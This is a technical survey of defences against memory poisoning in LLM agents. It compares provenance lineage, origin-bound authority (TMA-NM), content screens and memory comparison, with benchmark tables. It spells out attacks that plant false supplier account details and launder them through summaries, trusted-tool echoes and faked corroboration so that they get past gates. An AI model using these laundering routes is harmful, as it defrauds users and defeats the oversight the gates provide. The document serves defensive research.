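| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

With τ at 0.30, the taint survives three steps and would just survive a fourth, where the weight is 0.31, but it would disappear at the fifth. If the fifth version has no other untrusted parent with a strong link, the software treats it as trusted and the gate can let the assistant pay the fraudster. Raising the threshold weakens the protection, though it may sound like a stricter setting.

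The paper recommends a threshold of at most 0.10 for five steps, although the formula allows anything below 0.216. The recommendation is lower because the tests covered only 0, 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 0.99 and 1. A threshold of 0.20 would also keep the taint. The introduction wrongly gives 0.30 as the limit for one step, when 0.50 also worked, and a later passage wrongly calls for a threshold below 0.10, when 0.10 itself is low enough.

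Operators should not copy these thresholds, because the researchers scripted the fall in weights instead of measuring it with a real judge. An attacker might also be able to lower a weight or keep a parent out of the record. If every known parent has a weight of 1, the weights don't fade, and any threshold below 1 works at any depth.

### What the MemLineage tests found

Ouyang and Hou first ran fixed attacks against a simulated agent. In one, an outsider without a registered key planted an entry that a particular phrase would activate. In another, hostile text came through an accepted route, such as a tool result, and the agent stored it under its own key. In the last, a laundering attack, the agent summarised external text and signed the summary. For these tests, the full system gave every known parent a weight of 1.

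| Defence | Unregistered writer | Accepted route | Laundered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| Signatures and log only | Blocked | Attack succeeded | Attack succeeded |
| MemLineage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Signatures stop an outsider from inserting an entry directly, but they do not stop the laundered summary, because the agent wrote it and its signature is valid. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), which proposes a similar signed format, therefore uses both a hash that reveals tampering and a provenance record that leads back to the user's request.

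The simulation can check that each part works, but it cannot estimate how often real attacks would succeed. The attacker always sends the same text, and the simulated agent always follows it if the defence lets it through. A thousand repetitions gave identical results, which confirms that the program is consistent but adds no evidence about real models. The simulation also cannot show whether a model would save the text or how an attacker would adapt after failing. When the researchers ran the attacks once on GPT-5.3-Codex, none succeeded even without a defence, because the user's question was unrelated to the planted action.

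In a more realistic test, live models summarised a vendor document in one session and used the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex attempted the unwanted email in 25% of 20 trials, compared with none under MemLineage. The 95% confidence intervals, 11% to 47% and 0% to 16%, overlap slightly. GPT-5.4-mini attempted it in two of ten trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. GPT-5.2 never attempted it.

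The researchers also used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out tasks while some of the tool results contain injected instructions. They paired three banking tasks with two attacks, giving six combinations. With ordinary settings and no defence, the attack succeeded in one of the six. They then made the agent vulnerable by having it treat records in tool results as trusted instructions. With this change, the attack succeeded in all six combinations both with no defence and with signatures alone, but in none with MemLineage.

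These six pairs test the gate more than the memory. AgentDojo has no persistent memory, and the researchers took the trusted payment details from the benchmark's answers. A real product would need a dependable source for those details, such as the bank's invoice records.

Blocking the attack did not always mean the user's task was completed. When the gate refused outright, the vulnerable agent completed two of six tasks, the same as with no defence. Replacing the attacker's recipient or amount with details from a trusted bill raised this to four. Removing the untrusted text and trying again also led to four completed tasks, but the gate blocked 31 calls, compared with four when it replaced the details.

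### Displayed and enforced labels

A product can show the label to the user. If the assistant recommends the supplier and displays "from a shared travel document, last edited by an outside account", the employee has a reason to check with purchasing. Displaying the label is particularly useful for advice, which MemLineage's gate does not restrict. The label works only if the employee notices and understands it.

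The software can also give the label to the model as text. MemLineage places each retrieved entry between markers that include its trust level. A model may then prefer the employee's own statement over a line from a document, but nothing forces it to, and any hostile text is in the same context.

With enforcement, a gate rather than the model decides whether a tool call goes through. Suppose the hostile entry leads the assistant to call the payment tool with the fraudster's account number. Before the call runs, the gate checks the trust levels in the markers, without relying on the model's account of which entries it used. If the account number comes from an untrusted entry, the gate blocks the payment. This works only if the label is right and every route to a payment passes through the gate.

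A gate triggered by any untrusted material in the context, like the outgoing-tool block, also stops legitimate payments. MemLineage can instead specify which sources may supply each detail of an action. For example, the recipient of a transfer can come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from a note in a shared document. Ouyang and Hou compared the two approaches on 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material. Checking the source of each detail allowed nine of the actions and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values, whereas the whole-context rule allowed none of the actions.

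The gate can also be stricter for riskier actions. *MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory shared by several agents, in which the software first removes any entry that the requesting agent is not allowed to read. It then ranks the remaining entries by their relevance to the request multiplied by a trust score, which falls if an ancestor is poisoned or private. An answer needs a supporting entry with a score of at least 0.30, a high-risk action needs 0.85, and other actions need 0.60. The gate also blocks a high-risk action if any entry supporting it has an untrusted ancestor.

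MAP-Graph succeeded on 95% of 2,700 synthetic tasks but chose the exact decision the benchmark specified in only 73%. The success rate is higher because a safe intervention, such as asking for another check, can count as a success even when the benchmark specified a different response. The tasks came with trust and permission fields already filled in, and the researchers cleared the memory after each task. The test therefore supports using a gate when the labels are correct, but it doesn't show whether the software can produce those labels itself or keep them accurate between sessions.

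## Do source labels survive rewriting by the assistant?

A source label survives rewriting only if the software copies it to the new entry. Language models can't be relied on to mention the source, because they tend to store outside text as if it came from the user. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, asked several open models to write helpful memories from labelled observations, without telling them to track trust. In 96 malicious cases adapted from AgentDojo, between 96% and 100% of the entries presented outside text as the user's history, an established procedure or something the user had confirmed.

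An entry can lose the record of its origin without causing immediate harm. With Qwen2.5-3B, 99% of the entries had lost this record, but only 8% of the attacks led to the harmful action in the next task. Prompting the model to write the source into the text did not help. In 30 synthetic attacks on the same model, 97% succeeded with such cues in the entry and 87% without them. Qwen2.5-3B is small by current standards, and newer models may word their entries more carefully.

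Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways for an attacker to launder an entry, hiding its untrusted origin while keeping its effect:

- **Self-summarisation.** The assistant summarises the travel document and saves a note that the company uses a particular supplier. The note is now the assistant's own, and nothing in its wording points to an outside document.
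- **Trusted-tool echo.** The assistant passes the supplier's account number to the company's booking tool, which returns it as part of an itinerary. Because the company trusts the tool, the number appears to come from a trusted source.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The fraudster puts the same claim in the shared document, on a website and in an email. The assistant saves three entries that agree, and a rule that counts agreement treats the claim as confirmed.

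### Malleability and the three results

A defence is malleable if laundering can give an entry more authority than it had before. In Louck's notation, a defence D assigns each entry x one of three levels of authority, in the order

untrusted ⊏ agent ⊏ trusted,

where ⊏ means "has less authority than". Let τ be any sequence of laundering steps. D is malleable if, for at least one entry and one sequence,

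D(τ(x)) ⊐ D(x).

It is non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ⊑ D(x) for every entry and every sequence, so rewriting can only lower an entry's authority or leave it unchanged.

The security condition is that an entry of untrusted origin may not authorise a consequential action unless someone entitled to raise its authority has done so. Louck states three results about this condition.

1. Rules based on content or derivation edges fail. A derivation edge is the recorded link between an entry and the text it came from. If a rule depends on the wording, or on an edge that laundering can break, an untrusted entry can end up authorising an action.
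2. Binding to origin at write time is necessary. If the system does not fix an entry's origin when it saves the entry, the same failure occurs.
3. Origin-bound authority is sufficient, provided that only two things can raise it: agreement from at least k independent trusted sources, or a fresh authorisation from the user for that particular action.

### Which parts a computer checked

Louck described the memory in TLA+, a specification language, and used a program called TLC to check every state the description allows. The model is small, with three memory slots, at most two sessions and k set to 2. For each of the first two results, TLC only had to find one failure. The failure for content and derivation rules takes three steps: the system saves an untrusted entry, the assistant paraphrases it, and the assistant acts on the paraphrase. For the third result, TLC checked all 3,270 reachable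 states and found no violation.

A real assistant may have thousands of entries, so Louck extended the third result beyond the small model. He first defined an inductive invariant, a condition that still holds after any single step if it held before. TLC checked every step from every state of the small model that met the condition, including states the system could never reach, and no step broke it. Louck then argues by hand that the result holds for any number of entries and sessions, because the reasoning about individual steps never uses that number. He leaves a fully mechanised proof of the unlimited case to future work.

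The model also assumes a solution to the hardest practical problem, which is deciding which origin a summary should inherit. Its paraphrasing step can change an entry's text and derivation edge but not its recorded origin. In a product, a summary is usually a new entry, so the software has to determine its origin.

Taken literally, the first result is too strong, because a rule that refuses every action never lets an attack through, whatever it reads. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, state the limit as a trade-off. Suppose a system sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote it. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value from a legitimate record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's record. They prove that

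p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases. TV, the total variation distance, measures how easy they are to tell apart on a scale from 0 to 1. If the fraudster copies a genuine approved-supplier line so well that the distance is zero, the system has to accept both lines equally often, so refusing the fraudster 90% of the time would mean refusing the travel coordinator 90% of the time.

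### How TMA-NM decides on a payment

Louck's own design, TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable), sets each entry's authority when the system saves it. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action, the assistant's own notes can only inform its answers, and outside text has no authority to act. A note derived from outside text stays untrusted. A trusted tool's output is also treated as untrusted if any of its input was, so the software does not need to inspect what happens inside the tool.

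Suppose the employee asks the assistant to settle the travel invoices, and it proposes a payment to an account number from memory. The software then takes these steps:

1. It reads the detail that matters for security from the payment call, in this case the account number.
2. It looks among the retrieved memories for untrusted entries that point to this number. If it finds none, it allows the payment.
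3. If it finds any, it counts the independent trusted sources that vouch for the number, such as the company's supplier register and the bank's confirmation service. If there are at least two, it raises the authority of the entries and allows the payment.
4. If there are fewer than two, it looks for a fresh authorisation from the employee. This covers one tool, account number and amount, and works only once. If the assistant changes the account number after the employee has approved it, the authorisation is void.
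5. If there is no such authorisation, it refuses the payment.

The software adds each decision to a log in which later changes are detectable.

The coordinator's supplier passes at step 3 if both the register and the bank have its account. The fraudster's supplier fails, so the payment goes through only if the employee approves it. Two sources count as independent only if they have separate identities, separate administrators and no shared source of data. If the bank's service copied the company's register, the two would count as one source.

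### Results on eight models

Louck tested TMA-NM on MEM-INV-Bench, which covers 12 fields, including payroll and healthcare, and five kinds of action, such as payments and changes to settings. Eight models from six companies each faced 24 direct attacks and 24 through each laundering route. An attack counted as successful if the attacker's action went ahead.

The benchmark compares TMA-NM with three kinds of defence. Content scoring judges whether an entry looks harmful or whether several entries agree. Lineage tracking, as in MemLineage, follows recorded links between an entry and what it was derived from. Single-session flow control, best known from CaMeL and FIDES, tracks how untrusted data moves through one task. *PerMIT* describes both systems. CaMeL keeps the model that plans the task apart from the untrusted data and attaches permissions to individual values. FIDES labels data by trust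 and can hide untrusted tool results from the main model, or let a separate model extract information from them in a fixed format. Such strictness can keep an assistant from finishing its work. AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, reports that its versions of CaMeL completed none of them.

All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted support | Legitimate actions run without asking, no trusted support |
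|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Content scoring | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Lineage | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Single-session flow control | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Louck reports that TMA-NM stopped all 192 direct attacks and all 192 attempts by each laundering route, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 2.0% for each attack success rate. The laundering column averages the three routes. Without a defence, self-summarisation succeeded in 74% of attempts, the tool echo in 68% and manufactured corroboration in 61%. Lineage stopped manufactured corroboration but failed on the other two routes, which is why its laundering average is 47%.

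The last column covers legitimate actions that depend on an outside detail no trusted source confirms, so a low figure is safer. TMA-NM sends all of these actions to the user for approval. Its 100% figure for legitimate actions therefore applies only when two trusted sources are available, and Louck does not know how often that happens in practice.

### Which parts of the design do the work

In a separate study by Louck, undefended models carried out 44% of obvious attacks, 28% of disguised attacks and 22% of attacks written with knowledge of TMA-NM. TMA-NM stopped all 4,032 attempts, and the models completed 96% of the legitimate tasks, the same share as with no defence.

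Louck then removed parts of the design one at a time. Without origin binding, the attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Without the step in which trusted sources raise an entry's authority, the attacks still failed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. Removing the log changed neither the attack success rate nor the task completion rate, since the log only helps with later audits.

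The test with Mem0 is the most relevant to rewriting, because Mem0 rewords and merges what it stores. TMA-NM recorded the origins separately from the text that Mem0 rewrites. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 runs without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. Both versions allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions. The 96 attack runs came from only two scenarios, which Louck repeated eight times on each of six models.

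Louck also reproduced four published attacks. MemMorph steers an agent's choice of tools with false technical facts, MemoryGraft plants records of invented successes, Trojan Hippo sends out private data, and the fourth installs a hidden trigger through ordinary conversation. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Defence | Trojan Hippo | MemoryGraft | MemMorph | Conversational attack |
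|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 41 | 27 | 7 |
| Content judge | 44 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lineage | 78 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TMA-NM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The content judge, a language model that looks for malicious entries, also did poorly on laundered text. No threshold stopped every laundered attack without also blocking every legitimate action.

### How many sources should have to agree

Requiring more sources makes a forged confirmation harder to obtain but sends more legitimate actions to the user for approval. The software acts without asking only if at least k sources are available. If the register and the bank both confirm the coordinator's supplier, the payment goes through when k is 2, but the employee has to approve it when k is 3.

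Attacks failed at every threshold k from 1 to 4, but there were only 18 attempts at each, and the attacker in that test controlled no trusted source. When Louck let the attacker take over sources, one was not enough to defeat a threshold of 2, but with two independent sources 67% of attacks succeeded. Raising k to 3 brought this back to zero. If the two sources belonged to the same organisation, TMA-NM counted them as one and blocked the attack. A version that ignored ownership let 67% of these attacks through.

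Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments or changes to permissions. The user should authorise each of the most dangerous actions. A company with a single supplier register would have to rely on user approval for most payments, even with the two-source requirement.

### How strong the comparison is

Louck designed the tests, built the winning defence and wrote the versions of the competing defences used in the comparison. The results do not appear to have been independently replicated yet, although Louck has released the benchmark, the code and the formal models.

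The TMA-NM row contains zeros because TMA-NM refuses any action that depends on an untrusted entry without enough support, and the benchmark supplies the correct origin of each entry. The test confirms that the program applies this rule, but the interval of 0% to 2.0% does not estimate how often attacks would succeed in a product that sometimes gets origins wrong.

The 192 attempts probably repeat a few scenarios. Of the 32 undefended results for individual models and routes, 19 are exactly 16 successes out of 24, which would happen if the attack always succeeded in two of three scenarios and never in the third. Results from a few repeated scenarios are little evidence about other kinds of attack.

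The flow-control result depends on how Louck set up the baseline. The baseline treats everything retrieved from memory as trusted, so it must perform the same as no defence, and the table's rows for the two are identical. The result is a fair warning about using a single-session design with persistent memory, but as *PerMIT* points out, it does not show that every deployment of CaMeL or FIDES would fail. A product could store the trust labels with each entry and restore them in the next session, which the baseline does not do.

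The 47% figure is also narrower evidence against lineage than it seems, because the baseline assumes that a summary loses the link to its sources and then treats the summary as trusted. In its own tests, MemLineage blocked a laundered summary when it linked each new entry at full strength to everything in the context. In the test of published attacks, the lineage baseline failed against Trojan Hippo because it checked for conflicts with a company register, and the attacker's address did not conflict with anything in it. MemLineage's gate instead checks the trust labels of the entries behind an action.

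Louck also tested a stricter lineage rule on three models. It refused every action whose derivation was unclear, including legitimate ones. The success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero, but the tool echo still succeeded in 74% of attempts. Louck accepts that lineage would also stop the echo if it carried the original source's label through the tool, and counts such a system as a form of TMA-NM. The label that a summary or tool result inherits matters more than the name of the design.

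TMA-NM also has a permissive default. At step 2, it allows the payment if it finds no untrusted entry that points to the account number. If the fraudster splits the number across several entries and the assistant reassembles it, the software may not link the number to those entries. Louck acknowledges this gap and proposes attaching the origin to each value as it moves through the system, but leaves that to future work.

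### When the label is wrong

Lin and colleagues note that TMA-NM relies on the software to identify origins correctly, an assumption Louck states explicitly. The software determines the origin from the channel through which the text arrives, such as the user's prompt or an authenticated tool, never from the text itself. A forged statement that the finance department has verified the supplier therefore doesn't change the text's recorded origin.

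The channel that text arrives through can still give a wrong idea of who wrote it. A calendar search for meetings in June has a trusted input, but the result may include an invitation written by the fraudster. Louck proposes trusting only an approved list of tools with authoritative data, which should exclude a calendar that accepts outside invitations. *PerMIT* treats every tool's output as untrusted, so it needs no list, but the user has more to confirm.

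Xu and colleagues tested how a memory gate performs when the records it relies on are wrong or missing. Their design gives each claim in an entry the authority of its least trusted source, and requires a recorded user confirmation for payments and other risky actions. With correct records, no attack succeeded. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of actions as less risky than they were, 11.2% did. Missing records were safer because the gate treats them as untrusted. When 20% of the source records were missing, no attack succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through fell to 81%.

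Widely used products already produce text that such a gate could mislabel. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both compact long conversations into summaries. Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 of these automatic compactions, and in every one the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. A system that assumes every user message comes from the user would attribute the summary to the user, including anything it repeats from a hostile document.

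The researchers tested how much this matters using Progent, a tool that sets a policy on which actions to permit based on the user's request. They changed it to write a new policy for every request, because the agent completed only 12% of later tasks under a policy fixed at the start, compared with 68% under the new policies. In one test, the user had given the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice stated a different account as ordinary information. Progent never permitted payment to the attacker's account when it worked from the user's own words, but when it worked from a leading model's summary, it did so in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another. The summarising models often flagged planted instructions as suspicious, but rarely flagged a planted account number.

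Fei and colleagues propose giving the assistant and the permission check different texts. The software adds a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and keeps the message word for word. The assistant reads the summary, but the permission check receives only the tagged messages and blocks every action if one is missing, altered or out of order. In 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, no attacker's action went through.

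This protects an account number that the employee has typed. If the employee only says to pay the approved supplier, the number has to come from somewhere else, and the tags do not show whether the travel document is genuine. Fei and colleagues conclude that the system has to authenticate the document's source to establish that.

### Biased advice gets through

Like the outgoing-tool block, TMA-NM does not restrict advice, although the assistant is supposed to show where the information came from. In Louck's tests, biased answers remained common under every defence, including TMA-NM, so the marketing agency can still get its client recommended first.

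Advice can also lead to an action. Louck lets the assistant act on details from the user's own request without prompting the user. If an employee accepts the recommendation and types the supplier's name into a new request, the name from the agency's text becomes part of a user instruction. An account number taken from the untrusted entry would still need support, but a booking that requires only the name might not.

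*PerMIT* also addresses the advice, because its planning model cannot read unconfirmed entries. Under its central theorem, the assistant behaves identically in two runs with different untrusted memories if the user input, random choices, timing, confirmation screens and confirmation decisions are the same. A supplier line that the employee has never seen therefore cannot affect the recommendation, although it can once the employee confirms it. The proof covers runs of any length, and the proof checker Lean verified its core for a single user.

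When PerMIT's gate approved every request, between 0% and 10% of attacks in the Trojan Hippo tests succeeded, depending on the model. None succeeded when a language model decided which requests to approve. In a detailed check on three assistants, the reviewing models also rejected between 8% and 32% of the legitimate requests they received.

TMA-NM is stricter than PerMIT about what an approval covers. In PerMIT, once an employee confirms an account number for the payment tool, the assistant can use it there again for other amounts and in other tasks. TMA-NM requires a new authorisation for each payment that lacks two trusted sources. A company worried mainly about payments has more reason to tie each approval to a single transaction, while one worried about slanted advice has more reason to hide untrusted entries.

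A less drastic option is to rank untrusted entries lower in the search, so that they influence fewer answers. Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Arulnidhi Karunanidhi in which plain false statements got past content screening. Stronger ranking penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but they could also push out legitimate evidence from those sources, such as the coordinator's document in the travel example.

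## Can software screen out harmful memories before they are stored?

Software can catch many entries that contain hostile instructions, but it is unlikely to catch a plain false statement, such as one that names a supplier nobody approved. Content screening checks an entry's wording and meaning instead of its source. A good screen would help most with biased advice, which TMA-NM and the outgoing-tool block do not restrict.

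### Five kinds of screen

| Screen | What it checks | Usual stage | Weakness with the supplier line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | Fixed phrases and formats, such as commands or passwords | Before storage | A plain statement matches no pattern |
| Trained injection classifier | Resemblance to known injections | Before storage | The line resembles ordinary business text |
| Model as judge | The meaning of the text, following written guidelines | Either | The judge does not know whom purchasing approved |
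| Contradiction check | Conflicts with existing entries | Before storage | There may be no earlier entry about suppliers |
| Comparison of related memories | Whether one memory leads to a different conclusion from the rest | Retrieval | There may be nothing to compare it with |

A screen before storage runs once for each write, while the travel document is still available. A check at retrieval has to run every time the assistant uses its memory, but it can take the user's question into account and catch entries stored before the screen existed. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses one such retrieval check for comparison, in which a second model removes manipulative or incoherent text from the retrieved memories before the assistant receives them.

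The security company Forcepoint proposes combining several checks before storage, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. An entry's risk score rises if its wording is meant to shape future behaviour or if it introduces an unfamiliar vendor. Bank details and payment instructions add more to the score, whatever their source. If a new entry conflicts with an existing one about the official travel provider, the software holds the new entry until the user confirms it. SSGM, a framework described in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), is stricter and blocks any update that breaks preset consistency rules.

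Both designs favour whichever entry arrived first. If the employee has no supplier on record, the software stores the fraudster's entry because it contradicts nothing. The software then holds or vetoes the travel coordinator's correction.

### The assistant's own decision to save

The assistant does the first screening when it decides whether a line is worth saving. Pulipaka and colleagues tested how well six models made this decision by hiding attacks in documents from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings and code. In 500 of the 700 test cases, the false entry was about things such as the user's preferences or beliefs, and in the other 200 it was meant to change how an agent used its tools. They counted a write only if another model judged that the stored entry kept the attacker's meaning.

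To test later use separately, the researchers placed 400 false entries in memory among harmless ones and began new sessions without the original document. Half of the new requests were related to the false entry. The use rate is the share of sessions in which the false entry changed the assistant's behaviour, counting only sessions in which the system had retrieved it.

The figures below are percentages. The write rates are for assistants that save entries themselves, and the use rates are for related requests.

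| Model | Write rate, preferences and beliefs | Write rate, agent actions | Use rate after retrieval, preferences and beliefs | Use rate after retrieval, agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 97.0 | 42 | 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 91.5 | 54 | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 6.5 | 69 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 67.0 | 83 | 89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 81.0 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 88.5 | 85 | 80 |

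Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom stored entries about agent actions, but once such an entry was in its context, the entry influenced 60% of related tasks. Lin and colleagues warn against treating this rate as the success rate of the whole attack. Measured from the document to the changed action, attacks succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, when the later request was related, and in at most 5% when it was unrelated.

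Write rates were lower for every model when a separate memory manager did the saving, but they still reached 86% for preferences and beliefs. GPT-5.5 also stored fewer false entries in setups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's than in its own, so these rates depend on the memory tool and how the product presents documents, as well as on the model.

Pulipaka and colleagues then tried to improve the models' decisions about what to save by giving them better instructions. An explicit rule against saving memories from outside content reduced Gemini's write rate for preferences and beliefs from 88.6% to zero, but GPT-5.5's fell only to 94.6%. An automatically optimised version of the rule brought GPT-5.5 down to 1.2% and Kimi to 6.2%. When the attacker optimised against the new rule, the rates rose to 15.2% for GPT-5.5 and 64.6% for Kimi. The models still saved what users directly asked them to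 save, so the instructions are worth including, but a product should not rely on them alone.

They also tested a scanner that finds and removes the hostile passage before the assistant receives the document. The best model scored above 0.96 for locating the passage. Another detector, trained on the assistant's internal activity, was good at separating attacked documents from harmless ones with as few as 125 training examples, but it needs access to the model's internals. Both tests used documents containing attacks designed to trigger a save, and such attacks are easier to spot than a false fact in an ordinary sentence.

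### How well rules, classifiers and judges detect injections

A screen's detection rate means little without its false-alarm rate, because a screen that flags everything catches every attack. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured both rates for ten configurations, including Aegis, the open-source memory software from Karunanidhi's company. Aegis has four stages: checks on length and format, a search for passwords and personal data, rules for known injections, and a language model that classifies the text.

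The table shows the percentage of items that each screen flagged. A direct injection addresses the model openly, while an indirect one sits in a tool result. The trigger-word test uses harmless sentences containing words that often occur in attacks.

| Screen | Direct injections | Indirect injections | Harmless text with trigger words | Ordinary memory entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern rules | 14.4 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
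| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 (classifier) | 41.4 | 66.0 | 42.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (classifier) | 22.8 | 0 | 6.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9 | 67.2 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7 | 93.2 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Aegis, first three stages | 14.4 | 62.0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Aegis, all four stages with Haiku | 74.1 | 83.2 | 3.5 | 0 |

The DeBERTa classifier would reject more than two in five harmless notes that contain trigger words, which would be a serious problem for someone who works in security. The two judges rejected much less harmless text. Haiku alone caught more attacks than the four-stage Aegis pipeline that used the same model, at the same false-alarm rate.

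The Aegis abstract pairs the full pipeline's 83.2% detection rate with a 1.5% false-alarm rate, but the 1.5% is for the first three stages only. The full pipeline's false-alarm rate was 3.5%. The first three stages caught indirect injections only through the search for passwords and personal data, because the attacks contained strings that looked like credentials. The rules written to detect injections caught none of them.

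Speed is the main argument for keeping simple rules. The first three stages took tens of microseconds per item, while the trained classifiers took about 200 milliseconds. Software can therefore run those three stages on every write and use a model only for doubtful cases.

### Base rates

Hostile writes are probably rare for most users, so even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant considers 10,000 memory writes, of which 5 are hostile, and a screen detects 95% of hostile writes and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The expected results are

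hostile writes caught: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

harmless writes flagged: 9,995 × 0.01 = 99.95.

The screen catches about 5 hostile writes among about 105 alerts, so more than 95% of the alerts are false. The DeBERTa classifier, which wrongly flags 4% of ordinary entries, would raise about 400 false alerts.

Karunanidhi's Haiku judge flagged none of 750 ordinary entries, but its true false-alert rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or 40 in 10,000 ordinary entries. His test entries also came from templates, and real memories are likely to be more varied.

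One remedy is to screen only the writes that could have come from untrusted content. If all 5 hostile writes are among 1,000 that the assistant made after opening outside text, the same screen produces about 10 false alerts instead of 100, and roughly a third of its alerts are real. Aegis similarly runs its language model only on writes that are untrusted, of unknown origin, intended for shared memory or already flagged by a rule. This saves work but depends on accurate source labels.

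### False statements that contain no instruction

These calculations assume that the screen can recognise the attack. Karunanidhi tested an attack that gave the screen nothing to recognise, using LongMemEval, a benchmark in which an assistant answers questions from a long chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that stated the same wrong answer, such as a false number of music playlists. The exchanges contained no commands, and nobody refined them to get past the screen.

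Aegis blocked none of the 360 false exchanges, and the assistant's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. Karunanidhi argues that all content screening has this limit, because a screen would need the correct answer to detect a wrong one. The argument is persuasive for facts that only the user or the company can confirm, such as whether purchasing has approved a supplier.

The false exchanges made up only 1.2% of the stored history, but the attacker knew every question in advance and planted three false answers to each. The assistant retrieved 15 exchanges per question, and on average three of them were false. The drop to 30% therefore applies only to questions that an attacker has anticipated.

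Aegis also has a second defence, which ranks entries from untrusted sources lower at retrieval. It adds a similarity score with weight w_s to a trust score with weight w_t. The trust score is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for untrusted text, so an untrusted entry comes out ahead if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × w_t / w_s.

With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin was 0.175. The false exchanges had an advantage of about 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions, and the ranking made no significant difference. Changing the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

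When the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the stronger setting cut accuracy from 86% to 4% in a test with no attack, because the system no longer retrieved any of the exchanges that contained the answers. Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources instead of lowering the score of untrusted text, but he has not built or tested this.

### Comparing several memories

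A false entry may stand out when the assistant compares it with others on the same subject. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *A-MemGuard*, which screens entries when the assistant retrieves them.

1. The system retrieves several memories related to the user's request, four in the main tests.
2. The model reasons from each memory separately towards a response.
3. The software reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, and scores how far it departs from the others.
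4. It leaves out any memory whose score is above a threshold and stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson".
5. The model plans its response from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the model has to revise it.

If three memories lead to the company's usual booking process and one leads to an unknown supplier, the software leaves out the one that leads to the supplier. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes this as a check before an update is saved. In Wei and colleagues' design, however, the false entry is already in memory, and the check only keeps it out of the response.

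Tests of the method used one agent that answers general-knowledge questions and another that works with health records. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded in the final task. DPR and REALM are two ways of retrieving memories.

| Model and retrieval method | Questions: no defence | Questions: A-MemGuard | Health records: no defence | Health records: A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
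| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 36.0 | 23.3 | 100 | 36.2 |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 48.1 | 42.9 | 100 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 28.2 | 18.0 | 100 | 12.8 |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 53.8 | 34.4 | 100 | 6.4 |

The paper's main claim is a reduction of over 95%. That matches the retrieval stage of the health-record tests, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less, but most reductions in final success were much smaller. In another test, where the attack entered memory through ordinary-looking queries, success fell from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama.

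A-MemGuard had a mixed effect on normal work. With GPT-4o-mini and DPR, accuracy on harmless health-record tasks fell from 83.0% to 71.3%, while accuracy on general questions rose from 63.0% to 76.7%. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) later tested A-MemGuard on MPBench with the newer GPT-5.6-terra. It reduced attack success from 26.7% to 13.1%, the best result of any content-based defence on that model, but also reduced accuracy on harmless long conversations from 50.2% to 38.1%. *SAFE-Mem* proposes a rival defence based on who has authority over each statement, and reports an attack success rate of 2.6% for it.

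Comparing memories works better when the system retrieves more of them. In the health-record test with Llama and DPR, attack success was 42% when the system retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. Each extra memory requires another round of reasoning before the assistant can answer. A personal memory may not have eight entries on a topic such as travel suppliers. With only one entry there is nothing to compare, and the adapted version of A-MemGuard in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check.

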